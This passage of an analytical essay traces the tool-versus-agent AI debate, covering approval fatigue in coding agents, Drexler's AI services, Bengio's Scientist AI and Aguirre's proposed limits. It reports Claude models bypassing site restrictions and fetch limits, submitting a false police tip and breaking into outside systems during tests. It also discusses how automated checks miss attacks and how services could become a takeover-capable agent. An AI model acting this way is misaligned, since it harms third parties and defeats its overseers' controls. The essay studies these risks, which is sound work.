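| Speed of the AI's part | Approval takes 50% of the time | Approval takes 10% | Approval takes 1% |
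|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The benefit of removing the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose the AI takes ten minutes to do a task and a person takes another ten to approve it. Dropping the approval makes the task twice as fast. If the AI later needs only one minute, dropping the approval cuts the total from 11 minutes to one, which is 11 times as fast. An owner who at first thought the approval was worth keeping might then change their mind.

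Trading firms had reached this point by 2012. In August of that year, faulty software lost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern was not surprised, because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many humans in its trading loops, and those it had would struggle to understand a fault before the losses mounted.

The law is less of a problem for tools when a person can approve a whole plan at once. Checking 100 steps at a minute each takes 100 minutes, while reading the plan might take five. One person can also supervise several AIs, so no waiting time is wasted, although that person's attention is still limited. Approval adds almost nothing to the total time when the slow part of the work is physical. If a drug trial lasts five years, a week spent deciding whether to start it adds less than half a percent.

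Gwern also doubted that human approval would keep improving the results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players left most moves to the programs and contributed by choosing among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

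A human check can be useful for years and then start causing errors. In chess, everyone could see when this happened because the game has an exact score. With a business plan or a medical treatment, people may disagree about whether a human reviewer is helping, and the reviewer may be protecting something the AI's score leaves out.

Gwern expected the pressure to adopt agents to be strongest in markets and war. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the overseers it had were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny. He thought regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but that the pressure would always be there.

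### Learning by choosing what to do

Gwern also argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose engineers want to know the temperature at which a part fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If they test parts at random temperatures, they need roughly 1,000 tests to find it to within about a degree. If they always test halfway between the highest temperature a part has survived and the lowest at which one has failed, they need about ten, because each test halves the remaining range. A program that can choose the next test has the same advantage over one that must learn from a fixed table of results.

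A system can get some data only by acting. Random movements of a robot arm would almost never include a successful grip, so a program trained only on records of them would have little to learn from. A program that tried its best guess, adjusted to the result and tried again could gradually improve. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions absent from the human games.

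Gwern, however, uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a hard question and which examples to study next. A program can do all of this and still only show its answer to a person. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a simulated game, and the finished program could have advised a human player. The learning argument is strong evidence that capable tools will make many decisions internally, which also makes them harder to inspect. It is evidence for action in the outside world only when a system needs information from there, as in a laboratory experiment or a conversation with a customer.

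Under Karnofsky's plan, a tool would collect data with less and less supervision. This would preserve much of the benefit of letting the tool choose experiments, but each approval still required would cause a delay, and by Amdahl's law those delays would limit the overall speedup.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so it has all of a tool's options as well as others. It can match the tool when the other actions are useless and do better when they help.

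He says the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and runs long enough to gain more from exploring than it loses. He also concedes that someone could accept the proof and still think the two kinds of system are equally intelligent, because "at least as good" can mean "equally good".

The proof also depends on assumptions that he doesn't list. It compares the best each system could do, but training may produce something much worse. It leaves out how hard each system is to build, though Gwern says elsewhere in the essay that more flexible systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. It also assumes that the agent is trying to do what its user wants. A misaligned agent could hold back from a harmful action but might have no reason to, and then its extra options make it worse than a tool. The proof is sound as a statement about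 what is possible, but a buyer who cares about safety could accept every step and still prefer the tool.

### Chatbots, then agents

The first widely used general-purpose AI systems seemed to support Karnofsky. From the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 until about the end of 2024, people mainly used language models by asking questions, reading the answers and deciding for themselves what to do. In 2023, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked how the forecast had turned out. One commenter credited Karnofsky with something like foreseeing the generative AI boom, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

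Some people thought both sides had been wrong. The models were far more general than supporters of tool AI had expected, but showed much less tendency to act than the institute's supporters had. They also took instructions less literally than the institute had feared. In 2017 Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, illustrated how hard it is to give an AI a sensible goal with the example of an AI told to fill a cauldron, which might flood the room to be sure the cauldron was full. A commenter in 2023 pointed out that ChatGPT already interpreted most requests with ordinary common sense.

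Another reader said that year that they would admit to having been very wrong about agents if the best systems in five years were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without a person in the loop. Systems moved beyond autocomplete well before the deadline. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that among the longest sessions, the time its programming agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping had risen from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months.

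Four months later, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) described about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Claude took about ten actions per instruction, and sometimes more than 100, reading files, editing code and running commands. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with activity from any company's coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

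In the same data, people still made some of the decisions Karnofsky wanted them to keep. They made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. People who knew more about the task gave Claude more to do per instruction, about 12 actions for experts and five for novices. The percentages are approximate because a Claude model classified the decisions by reading the sessions. The study also left out sessions that ran with no person present, where Claude's share would presumably be higher.

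Karnofsky's forecast therefore looked good in 2023 and poor by 2026. However, it was about AGI, and it may hold up better in fields other than programming, which is unusually suitable for agents because they can test their work immediately and often undo mistakes. Still, AI has moved toward agents since 2024, as Gwern predicted, and largely for the reason he gave.

### What step-by-step approval achieved

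Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stopped paying attention to what they were approving. The company then built an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and on 14 August made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

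Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

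The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage than an engineer whose company's database was at risk. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people let it run longer. Even so, the gap is so large that a person who clicks "approve" all day is probably a poor safeguard. Karnofsky's argument assumes that people judge the options a tool displays, but most of the testers didn't.

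Users seem to have paid more attention to larger decisions. When Claude presented a plan before starting work, they rejected it 39% of the time. Some may only have wanted a different design, so the rate doesn't measure how many dangers they caught. But it suggests that human review is more useful for a few important choices than for hundreds of small ones. Reviewing plans also takes much less time, so by Amdahl's law it limits the overall speedup less.

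### Where people still take advice

Advice-only AI has done very well in hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Its model can also generate 1,000 possible scenarios for a storm. Human specialists compare it with other models and issue the official forecast.

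*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. DeepMind's model did what a good tool should do, giving forecasters better information without controlling evacuation orders.

This arrangement loses little by requiring human approval. Models produce new forecasts every six or 12 hours, and evacuating people takes much longer than reading a map. The specialists also use aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Dan Brown, who runs the center's forecasting operations, said that individual models' predictions can change wildly from one run to the next.

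But the model now predicts a storm's path more accurately than the specialists do. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that by early September DeepMind's model was beating the official forecasts by as much as 30% five days ahead. It had also beaten them for most lead times the year before. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on a storm's strength.

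This could be the stage that advanced chess reached before human players became a burden. But Lowry points out that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Average error doesn't measure that benefit. Programmers could make a model's forecasts steadier too, so specialists may not always be needed for this, but people would still have to decide how much disruption a more accurate forecast is worth.

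### What autonomy has cost

When agents act on their own, their mistakes reach other people before anyone has reviewed them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed several kinds of mistake on real systems. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

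In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

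Anthropic attributed most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, since one that gave up at every error message would save little time. Gwern's proof assumes that an agent can learn when not to act, and these cases show that leading models have not reliably learned this.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company judged the real-world impact minimal but still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Much of the testing could evidently continue without that access.

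More serious cases had come to light earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. Such incidents therefore appear to be rare, although Anthropic relied on Claude to review the records flagged by a first scan. A tool that could only describe its attack would have done no damage in these cases.

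A return to approving every step might not have prevented all this. A person who saw the false tip before Claude sent it would probably have stopped it, but someone reviewing their hundredth form of the day might not have. Inside Anthropic, the automated check stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and destroying training jobs in progress. But in tests, the improved check still missed 7% of attacks designed to fool it, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

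### Technical need and commercial choice

The shift to agents happened partly for a technical reason. A model that writes code can find many of its mistakes only by running the code. If it can only suggest changes, a person has to run each version and report the errors, which is slow and doesn't draw on the person's judgement. Gwern's learning argument is most convincing here. But an agent can run code in a closed test environment, so the argument doesn't justify also giving it access to live websites or a company's main database.

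People also gave agents more freedom when the technology had not changed. The longest Claude Code sessions lengthened smoothly across several model releases, whereas a purely technical cause would probably have produced a jump with each new model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* concluded that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle. Trust and convenience seem to explain much of the increase. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that as users gained experience, they let Claude work without asking them to approve each action, but interrupted it more often. They had moved from checking every action to watching for problems.

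Customers were already reducing permission checks before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules allowing some commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the change. Business customers who adopted the automated check completed about 25% more proposed code changes, though this may be partly because keener users adopted it first.

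Most of the move away from tools since 2025 therefore looks like a choice. Chatbots showed that Karnofsky was right that capable AI could run as a tool, but he was wrong about what people would want from it. He had imagined that only a reckless programmer trying to grab power would choose agents. Instead, companies and customers removed approvals one at a time, usually after the AI had seemed to work, and often with some testing.

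Companies may not remain free to keep AI as a tool that needs human approval. A company that gave up a 25% gain in output could still compete, perhaps by selling to customers who value caution. But if approval takes half the time spent on a task, and AI then does the other half ten times as fast, a rival that skips approval will finish 11 tasks for every one the careful company completes. Few companies could accept that for long unless an agreement or a law required their rivals to seek approval too.

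## Designs meant to give the benefits without an agent

Karnofsky's tool can work only as fast as the person who approves its plans, so companies had a reason to stop using AI that way. Three later proposals address this problem in different ways. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, would divide the work among many AI systems with limited tasks, so that people need to closely supervise only some of the work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals, and to use it both to advise people and to check agents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would have governments ban the most dangerous combination of abilities, so that careful companies don't have to compete with reckless ones.

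### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) began with how companies already produce AI. Researchers pick a task, train a system to perform it and release a version that stays fixed until they replace it. Such a system provides what Drexler called a service. According to Rohin Shah's summary on LessWrong, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, a service does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time.

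A superhuman translator, for example, would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, because people write about all of them. But each job is to turn one text into another, and a system trained to do that quickly and well would gain nothing by spending effort on anything else. Drexler concluded that even vast knowledge of the world need not lead a system to make long-term plans.

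A large enough collection of services could do everything an AGI could, because one of them would develop new services. If a hospital needed a system to read a new kind of scan, some services would work out what the doctors wanted, and others would train, test and monitor the system. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". In a 2018 talk for EA Global, again titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "AGI". He avoided the term "AGI" because people who hear it tend to imagine an agent.

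In Drexler's account of recursive improvement, AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building tests and designing chips. People do these tasks, so if AI can eventually do any human task, it can do these too. Each advance then speeds up the work that leads to the next. None of the tasks requires a system that can do all the others, or one that alters itself. One program might discover a better training method, and a second might use that method to train a replacement for the first. The technology keeps improving, although no program changes after its developers release it.

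Drexler thought developing software centrally would usually work better than having each system modify itself. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, collects data from its whole fleet, trains new software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

He also answered people who expected a self-improving agent to come first. Such an agent, he argued, would have to become very good at developing AI before it was good enough at everything else to seize control of the world. Its makers would therefore have an excellent AI developer while it was still fairly harmless. They would naturally use it to speed up their ordinary research, in which they could inspect each part of the process. Combining all those abilities in one agent would be harder, and he saw no benefit in it.

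The research that METR examined at Anthropic largely fits this description. AI helps people write code and run experiments faster, people direct the work, and no model rewrites itself. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler asks "where is the self?" in AI-accelerated development, and says that such development needs no breakthrough in "self" improvement.

Drexler also disputed that human oversight must slow research down. He argued that people who participate in the work may hold up the next step, but that people can set objectives, or monitor what the systems produce and how many resources they use, while the work continues. He thought this guidance and monitoring would be enough for basic research, since a better training algorithm doesn't affect the outside world until somebody builds a product with it. Products need much more human involvement, but developers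 have to consult people anyway to find out what they want.

This partly answers Gwern's argument that competition will remove people from the loop. It depends on keeping research separate from the world, which has proved harder than Drexler assumed. During tests and internal work, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems and sent the false police tip.

Drexler proposes a more exact way to prevent manipulative advice, which is to score it by how well it works if someone follows it. In the example of the painful treatment, an adviser scored on recoveries could raise its score by hiding the pain. Under Drexler's method, the score is 90% whether or not the patient knows about the pain, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding it. This removes a motive to manipulate, but developers still have to choose the method. Drexler expected competition to favour appealing advice over good advice,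 as it already did with news.

### Whether services would turn into an agent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the report with Drexler and remained unconvinced. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations and wide reading and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. If many services needed the same general abilities, it would also be more efficient to build those abilities once, in one system.

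Shah expected the same because, in image recognition and language, a single network that learned a whole task had outperformed systems that engineers had divided into parts. Large language models have mostly proved them right, since the same model can translate a contract, write a program and explain a blood test. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that this considerably weakened his argument, though not decisively. In his more recent essay, he points out that the most advanced products now combine several models with other software, and that companies still organise the work around tasks.

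Both descriptions are accurate, but the difference matters for safety. Drexler's translator is safe partly because its training prepared it only to translate. A general model working as a translator is following instructions, and different instructions, perhaps hidden in the text it is translating, could make it do something else.

Services might also combine into an agent without anyone planning it. Ngo imagined a company that uses one AI to recommend strategy and another to carry it out. Once the chief executive can't improve on either AI's work, the company has no reason to keep a person between them. It connects the two and gives the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo saw another danger in the "overseer", a service that assigns work to all the others. To do this for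 any task, it would need broad knowledge and the ability to follow long plans. If it also had a goal of its own, it could use the other services to pursue it.

Drexler accepted that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought that people would probably build dangerous agents unless someone prevented it, and that AI services would make such agents easier to build. His case for safety depends on what people do with the services before anyone builds those agents.

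Drexler expected leaders to keep making the most important decisions, because strategy depends more on the quality of decisions than on their speed. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options. Where speed is essential, people can decide in advance how to respond, as governments do when planning for nuclear war. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to the way institutions build spacecraft. Several AI systems would propose competing plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose. Specialised systems would then carry out parts of the plan with fixed budgets, while monitors looked for problems. Drexler thinks the systems would find it difficult to cooperate secretly because their jobs set them against one another.

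This arrangement works only if everyone uses it, including people who would gain by abandoning it. Drexler hoped that the world could use superhuman security services to prepare its defences before any superhuman agent existed. In the comments on Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why there would be time for this. Someone who wanted to take over the world could assemble an agent from services as soon as the services were good enough, to act before the defences were ready.

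Shah, who was explaining Drexler's view and did not fully share it, replied that such an agent would probably not be much more capable than the services everyone else had. He added that existing training methods produced systems that planned over limited periods, so an agent with long-term plans might require a further discovery. Dai pointed out that Drexler's scheme included a service for long-term planning, and that a person in a hurry could remove the part that explains plans to people and feed the plans directly to machines. If a plan to cure cancer involved killing everyone, nobody would see it in time. Shah thought dangerous aims would be easier to find in a written plan than inside an agent, but he agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

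Events since then support Dai's view of how quickly people would turn services into agents. Companies began connecting chatbots to computers without waiting for superhuman security services. But today's agents are not superintelligent, so Drexler could still be right that the world will have strong AI defences before it has agents powerful enough to overwhelm them.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

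Drexler relied on limited tasks and rival systems to contain whatever goals an AI might have, whereas Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building an AI without goals. They say three things make an agent dangerous: intelligence, goals and "affordances" (ways of affecting the world). In their view, removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and reduces the affordances to reporting probabilities. They restrict two of the three in case one safeguard fails.

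Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" produces theories that could explain the available data, and gives each theory a probability. An "inference machine" then uses all the theories to work out the probability that a proposed answer, Y, is correct for a question, X:

P(Y given X) = sum over all theories of [P(theory) × P(Y given X and that theory)]

Suppose engineers ask whether a new battery will catch fire if they charge it quickly. In this invented example, one theory of the battery's chemistry has a 70% probability and implies a 1% chance of fire, while the other has a 30% probability and implies a 40% chance. The overall chance of fire is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. A system that used only the more probable theory would have answered 1%.

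For most questions there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the sum. The world model would express its theories as statements about causes and effects, and developers would use them to generate artificial examples for training the network. One promising technique, the generative flow network, learns to produce possible explanations in proportion to how well the data support them. Many other methods would keep only the best explanation.

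Bengio and colleagues also want to separate what is true from what people say. A language model that has read a thousand advertisements for a useless medicine may learn that "it works" is a likely sentence. Scientist AI would treat the advertisements as observations to explain. The medicine might work, or the sellers might be lying. The inference machine would estimate how likely it is that the medicine works, not how likely someone is to write that it does.

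The group's long-term plan is to build such a system from scratch. In the short term, it wants to further train an existing leading model to generate explanatory hypotheses. This would be faster, but the system might keep unwanted tendencies from its earlier training, such as giving answers people want to hear.

### Why it should have no goals

A chess program has a goal in the relevant sense because its training makes it favour winning over losing. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs, with equal credit for every correct answer, favours neither animal. But if its developers counted mistakes about cats twice, it would lean toward one answer for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to be as neutral as the equal-credit program on every question. Each question has exactly one correct probability, given the theories and the data, and a perfectly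 trained system would report it, so it could not choose a different answer to influence the reader.

The training score depends on how well the answers fit the theories, so nothing that happens in the world after an answer can raise it. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users can ask about an imaginary world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. An election forecast would then describe how people would vote if nobody had seen the forecast. The same method would solve the problem in Yudkowsky's example of a patient who dies because the AI predicts it.

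An official deciding whether to publish a flood warning needs to know how people will react to it, but this method forecasts only what would happen without the warning. Someone would have to ask a separate question about the effects of publication, which would bring back some of the influence that the designers wanted to exclude.

A more basic difficulty is that the argument applies to a perfectly trained system, which real networks only approximate. An imperfect network could make systematic errors that happen to favour some outcome. Bengio and colleagues reply that more computing power would bring the network closer to the single correct answer, so Scientist AI should become safer as it grows. They contrast this with evidence that today's systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. But getting very close to the correct answer might take enormous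 resources. Users would need to know how large the remaining errors were, and the group suggests reporting a margin of error with each probability.

### A check on agents, and a part for building them

Scientist AI could also supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit. If an agent running a laboratory proposed to charge the new battery quickly and the limit was 5%, the software would block it, because the estimate was 12.7%, whereas the system that trusted only its favourite theory would have allowed it.

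Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code already does a similar job. Bengio and colleagues hope to give people better reasons to trust the check. The limit would have to be very low for severe harms, because small risks add up. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The estimates must therefore be accurate even for very unlikely events, for which there is the least data. The checking system must also be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find harmful actions that the check does not recognise.

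The most serious objection to Scientist AI is that a program like Tallinn's "master" could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that a user might create such an agent by accident. A person could also use honest answers to design a biological weapon or a propaganda campaign.

They reply that a second copy of Scientist AI could examine questions and answers and withhold any that are too dangerous. This could work while a responsible organisation runs the system, but someone who stole the model could run it without the second copy. The group agrees that technical measures alone cannot solve this, and also calls for laws and international treaties.

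Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is now trying to build the system. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it called essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. The developers were still working on the components at that point. The argument that a complete Scientist AI would have no goals is based mainly on the mathematics of its training. The hardest test will be matching ordinary models on difficult scientific questions, because companies are unlikely to use a safer adviser that is much less capable.

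### Aguirre's forbidden combination

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, relies less on a particular design. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. In its chapter *Engineering the future*, he proposes allowing AI that lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and forbidding AI that has a high degree of all three. He made the case for tools again in May 2026, in the institute's podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

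| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Under Aguirre's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Allowed |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Superhuman oracle that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed, with strong safeguards |
| Agent that can do nearly all human work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |

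Aguirre compares the tools he would allow to a chainsaw, which can kill but does nothing until someone picks it up, and full AGI to a pet tiger. He would also let developers combine tools into larger systems that are general and highly capable, as Drexler proposed, provided that no component comes close to AGI and people can understand and control the whole.

Control here means that people would make the important decisions, and that any part acting by itself would come with a guarantee, consisting of a figure for how likely it is to fail and a good reason to believe that figure. Engineers already provide such figures for other dangerous machines. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof could eventually provide them for AI, for example by proving that a person can always switch a system off. In 2025, mathematical proof was possible for short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI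 to extend it to much larger programs. But a proof covers only what someone has stated precisely, and manipulation of the person who controls an off switch is harder to define than the switch itself.

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at tools. Biologists with powerful AI could still make great progress in medicine. He concedes that cures would take longer, which he considers a real drawback, but argues that humanity can always build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and almost everyone would still benefit. The exceptions are people who would die while waiting, so the argument depends on how dangerous one thinks it would be to build AGI sooner.

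### How governments would enforce it

A limit on computing power would be the main barrier. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than programs. Governments could cap the computing power that goes into a single model. Aguirre also wants the United States to develop security mechanisms inside the chips to help control their use. AI would remain a large industry, because companies could put their resources into improving and specialising smaller systems.

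Aguirre wants developers to face stricter liability for harm caused by systems that combine all three properties, which would give companies a financial reason to sell tools instead. He would also hold developers liable for systems that impersonate people. Liability is most useful against harms that a company could pay for. It does little to deter a developer who expects either enormous profits or a catastrophe after which nobody could sue.

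A fixed cap on computing power would allow more capable AI over time, because better algorithms get more from the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives yearly gains of 1.5 to 2.5 times. At that rate, after three years a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed roughly 3 to 16 times as much computing power when the cap was set.

Autonomy is even harder to limit, because developers can add it after training. A superhuman oracle would be legal under Aguirre's rule, but the loop that turned chatbots into agents would make it autonomous. Inspectors would have to monitor how people run models as well as how companies train them, and monitoring use becomes impossible once a company publishes a model for anyone to download. Aguirre accepts that users can usually remove the safeguards from such models, and he would restrict their release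 as governments restrict details of nuclear weapons.

Regulation could also affect products already on sale. When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, he could say that most AI systems left the important decisions to people. Coding agents have since become more autonomous and more capable, while the models inside them remain general. None can do nearly all human work, but regulators would still have to decide how much autonomy, capability and generality is too much. Low limits would take away products that companies already depend on.

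Countries would also have to trust one another to comply. Aguirre argues that a race between the United States and China would decide only which country superintelligence takes over first, so neither would gain by winning. This gives both governments a strong reason for restraint if they believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that thought it could control one would have a reason to cheat, and it would stand to gain more the more its rivals held back.

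### Whether tools alone could drive an explosion

Good's premises require AI that designs better AI. They do not require the AI to have its own goals or to be a single system, so removing agents does not by itself rule out an explosion. Drexler considered ordinary automated research the most direct path to one. He thought that people could readily control its pace but that the pace "has no obvious limit". His design might bring an explosion sooner, because nobody would have to invent a self-rewriting agent first.

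He expected people to keep control by guiding and monitoring the research from outside. That would not delay the work, but as the work sped up, the monitors would have less time to study each discovery. If the services made one important improvement a week, people could study it for a week. If they made 50 a week, people would have less than three and a half hours for each, even working day and night. AI could help with the monitoring, but people would then have to rely on its judgement about changes they had no time to examine.

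Services that run thousands of experiments without human approval are also not tools in Karnofsky's sense. A stricter version would require a person to approve every round of improvement. Suppose AI takes 30 days to develop an improvement and people take three days to review it, which allows about 11 rounds a year. If AI later does its part in one day and review still takes three, about 91 rounds fit in a year. If every round makes AI 5% more efficient, efficiency grows 1.7-fold in a year on the slower schedule and more than 80-fold on the faster one.

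Because the three-day review sets a minimum generation time, Ord's theorem rules out a mathematical singularity. An explosion in Good's sense would still be possible if the gains did not shrink too quickly. Tools alone could therefore drive one, even with a person approving every step. The protection from those approvals would depend on whether reviewers could still understand the 91st improvement as well as the first.

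Scientist AI would also leave an intelligence explosion possible. Bengio and colleagues list helping to build superintelligence among its main uses, because they think a system without goals would be safer for that work than agents. If they are right, using Scientist AI would reduce the danger of a misaligned AI passing its goals to its successors. But progress might still be too fast for governments to respond, and whoever controlled the system could gain a decisive lead. Using it to check agents could slow an explosion, but only if its operators treated an untested successor as a harm to prevent.

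Aguirre's proposal is the only one of the three that aims to prevent an explosion, but its rule about three properties would not be enough to do so. A system that did brilliant AI research on its own but could do little else would lack generality, so the rule would allow it with strong safeguards. Yudkowsky had pointed out that an explosion could start with AI of roughly this kind.

The design would depend mostly on the limit on computing power. The limit would stop developers from making progress by training ever larger models, but they could still improve the software. A cap on each model would also leave companies with plenty of chips for running AI researchers. If r is above 1 and experiments do not become a bottleneck, efficiency gains could keep accelerating under the cap. The cap might even ease that bottleneck, because once the largest permitted model stopped growing, the same chips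 could run more experiments close to its size.

To prevent an explosion rather than just slow it, governments would have to keep lowering the cap as software improved, or restrict automated AI research directly. To do either, they would need to know how quickly the software was improving, and AI companies publish little about that.

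## How the two debates changed estimates of AI risk

Because companies publish so little about their progress, people who estimate the risk from AI have to make their own assumptions about how fast it will improve and whether it will act for itself. Some have raised or lowered their estimates after changing one of these assumptions. Others did so for unrelated reasons, such as what experts in the field seemed to believe.

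### How speed and agency enter an estimate

The following example uses invented numbers. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and a 60% chance that the most capable AI systems will be agents, and treats the two as independent. The forecaster then judges how likely a catastrophe would be in each of four cases:

| | Agents | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | 30% | 8% |
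| **Slow takeoff** | 10% | 2% |

The overall risk is the average of these four figures, weighted by how likely each case is:

(0.18 × 30%) + (0.42 × 10%) + (0.12 × 8%) + (0.28 × 2%) ≈ 11.1%

If the forecaster then reads something that makes a fast takeoff or agents seem more likely, the total rises.

| Chance of fast takeoff | Chance of agents | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 15.4% |
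| 30% | 90% | 14.8% |
| 60% | 90% | 20.4% |

Making both changes adds 9.2 percentage points, slightly more than the sum of the two separate increases. In this example, a fast takeoff adds 20 points of risk if AI is an agent but only 6 if it is a tool, so evidence about takeoff speed matters more to someone who expects AI to be an agent.

The two probabilities may not be independent, because waiting for human approval is a greater disadvantage when AI is faster. The forecaster might keep the overall probabilities of 30% for fast takeoff and 60% for agents, but decide that agents are 90% likely if takeoff is fast and correspondingly less likely if it is slow. The overall risk would then rise from 11.1% to 12.4%, because the most dangerous case, fast takeoff with agents, becomes more likely.

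A forecaster can also change the risk figures for the four cases. If the forecaster halved both risks from agents because language models have behaved well, the 20.4% in the last row would fall to 10.5%. Two people who agree about speed and agency can therefore still give very different estimates of the danger.

### Karnofsky's change of mind, 2012 to 2016

When Karnofsky declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in May 2012, he did not estimate the overall risk from AI. Four years later he made that risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell. He summarised his reasons in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* on 6 September 2016 and explained them in full in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

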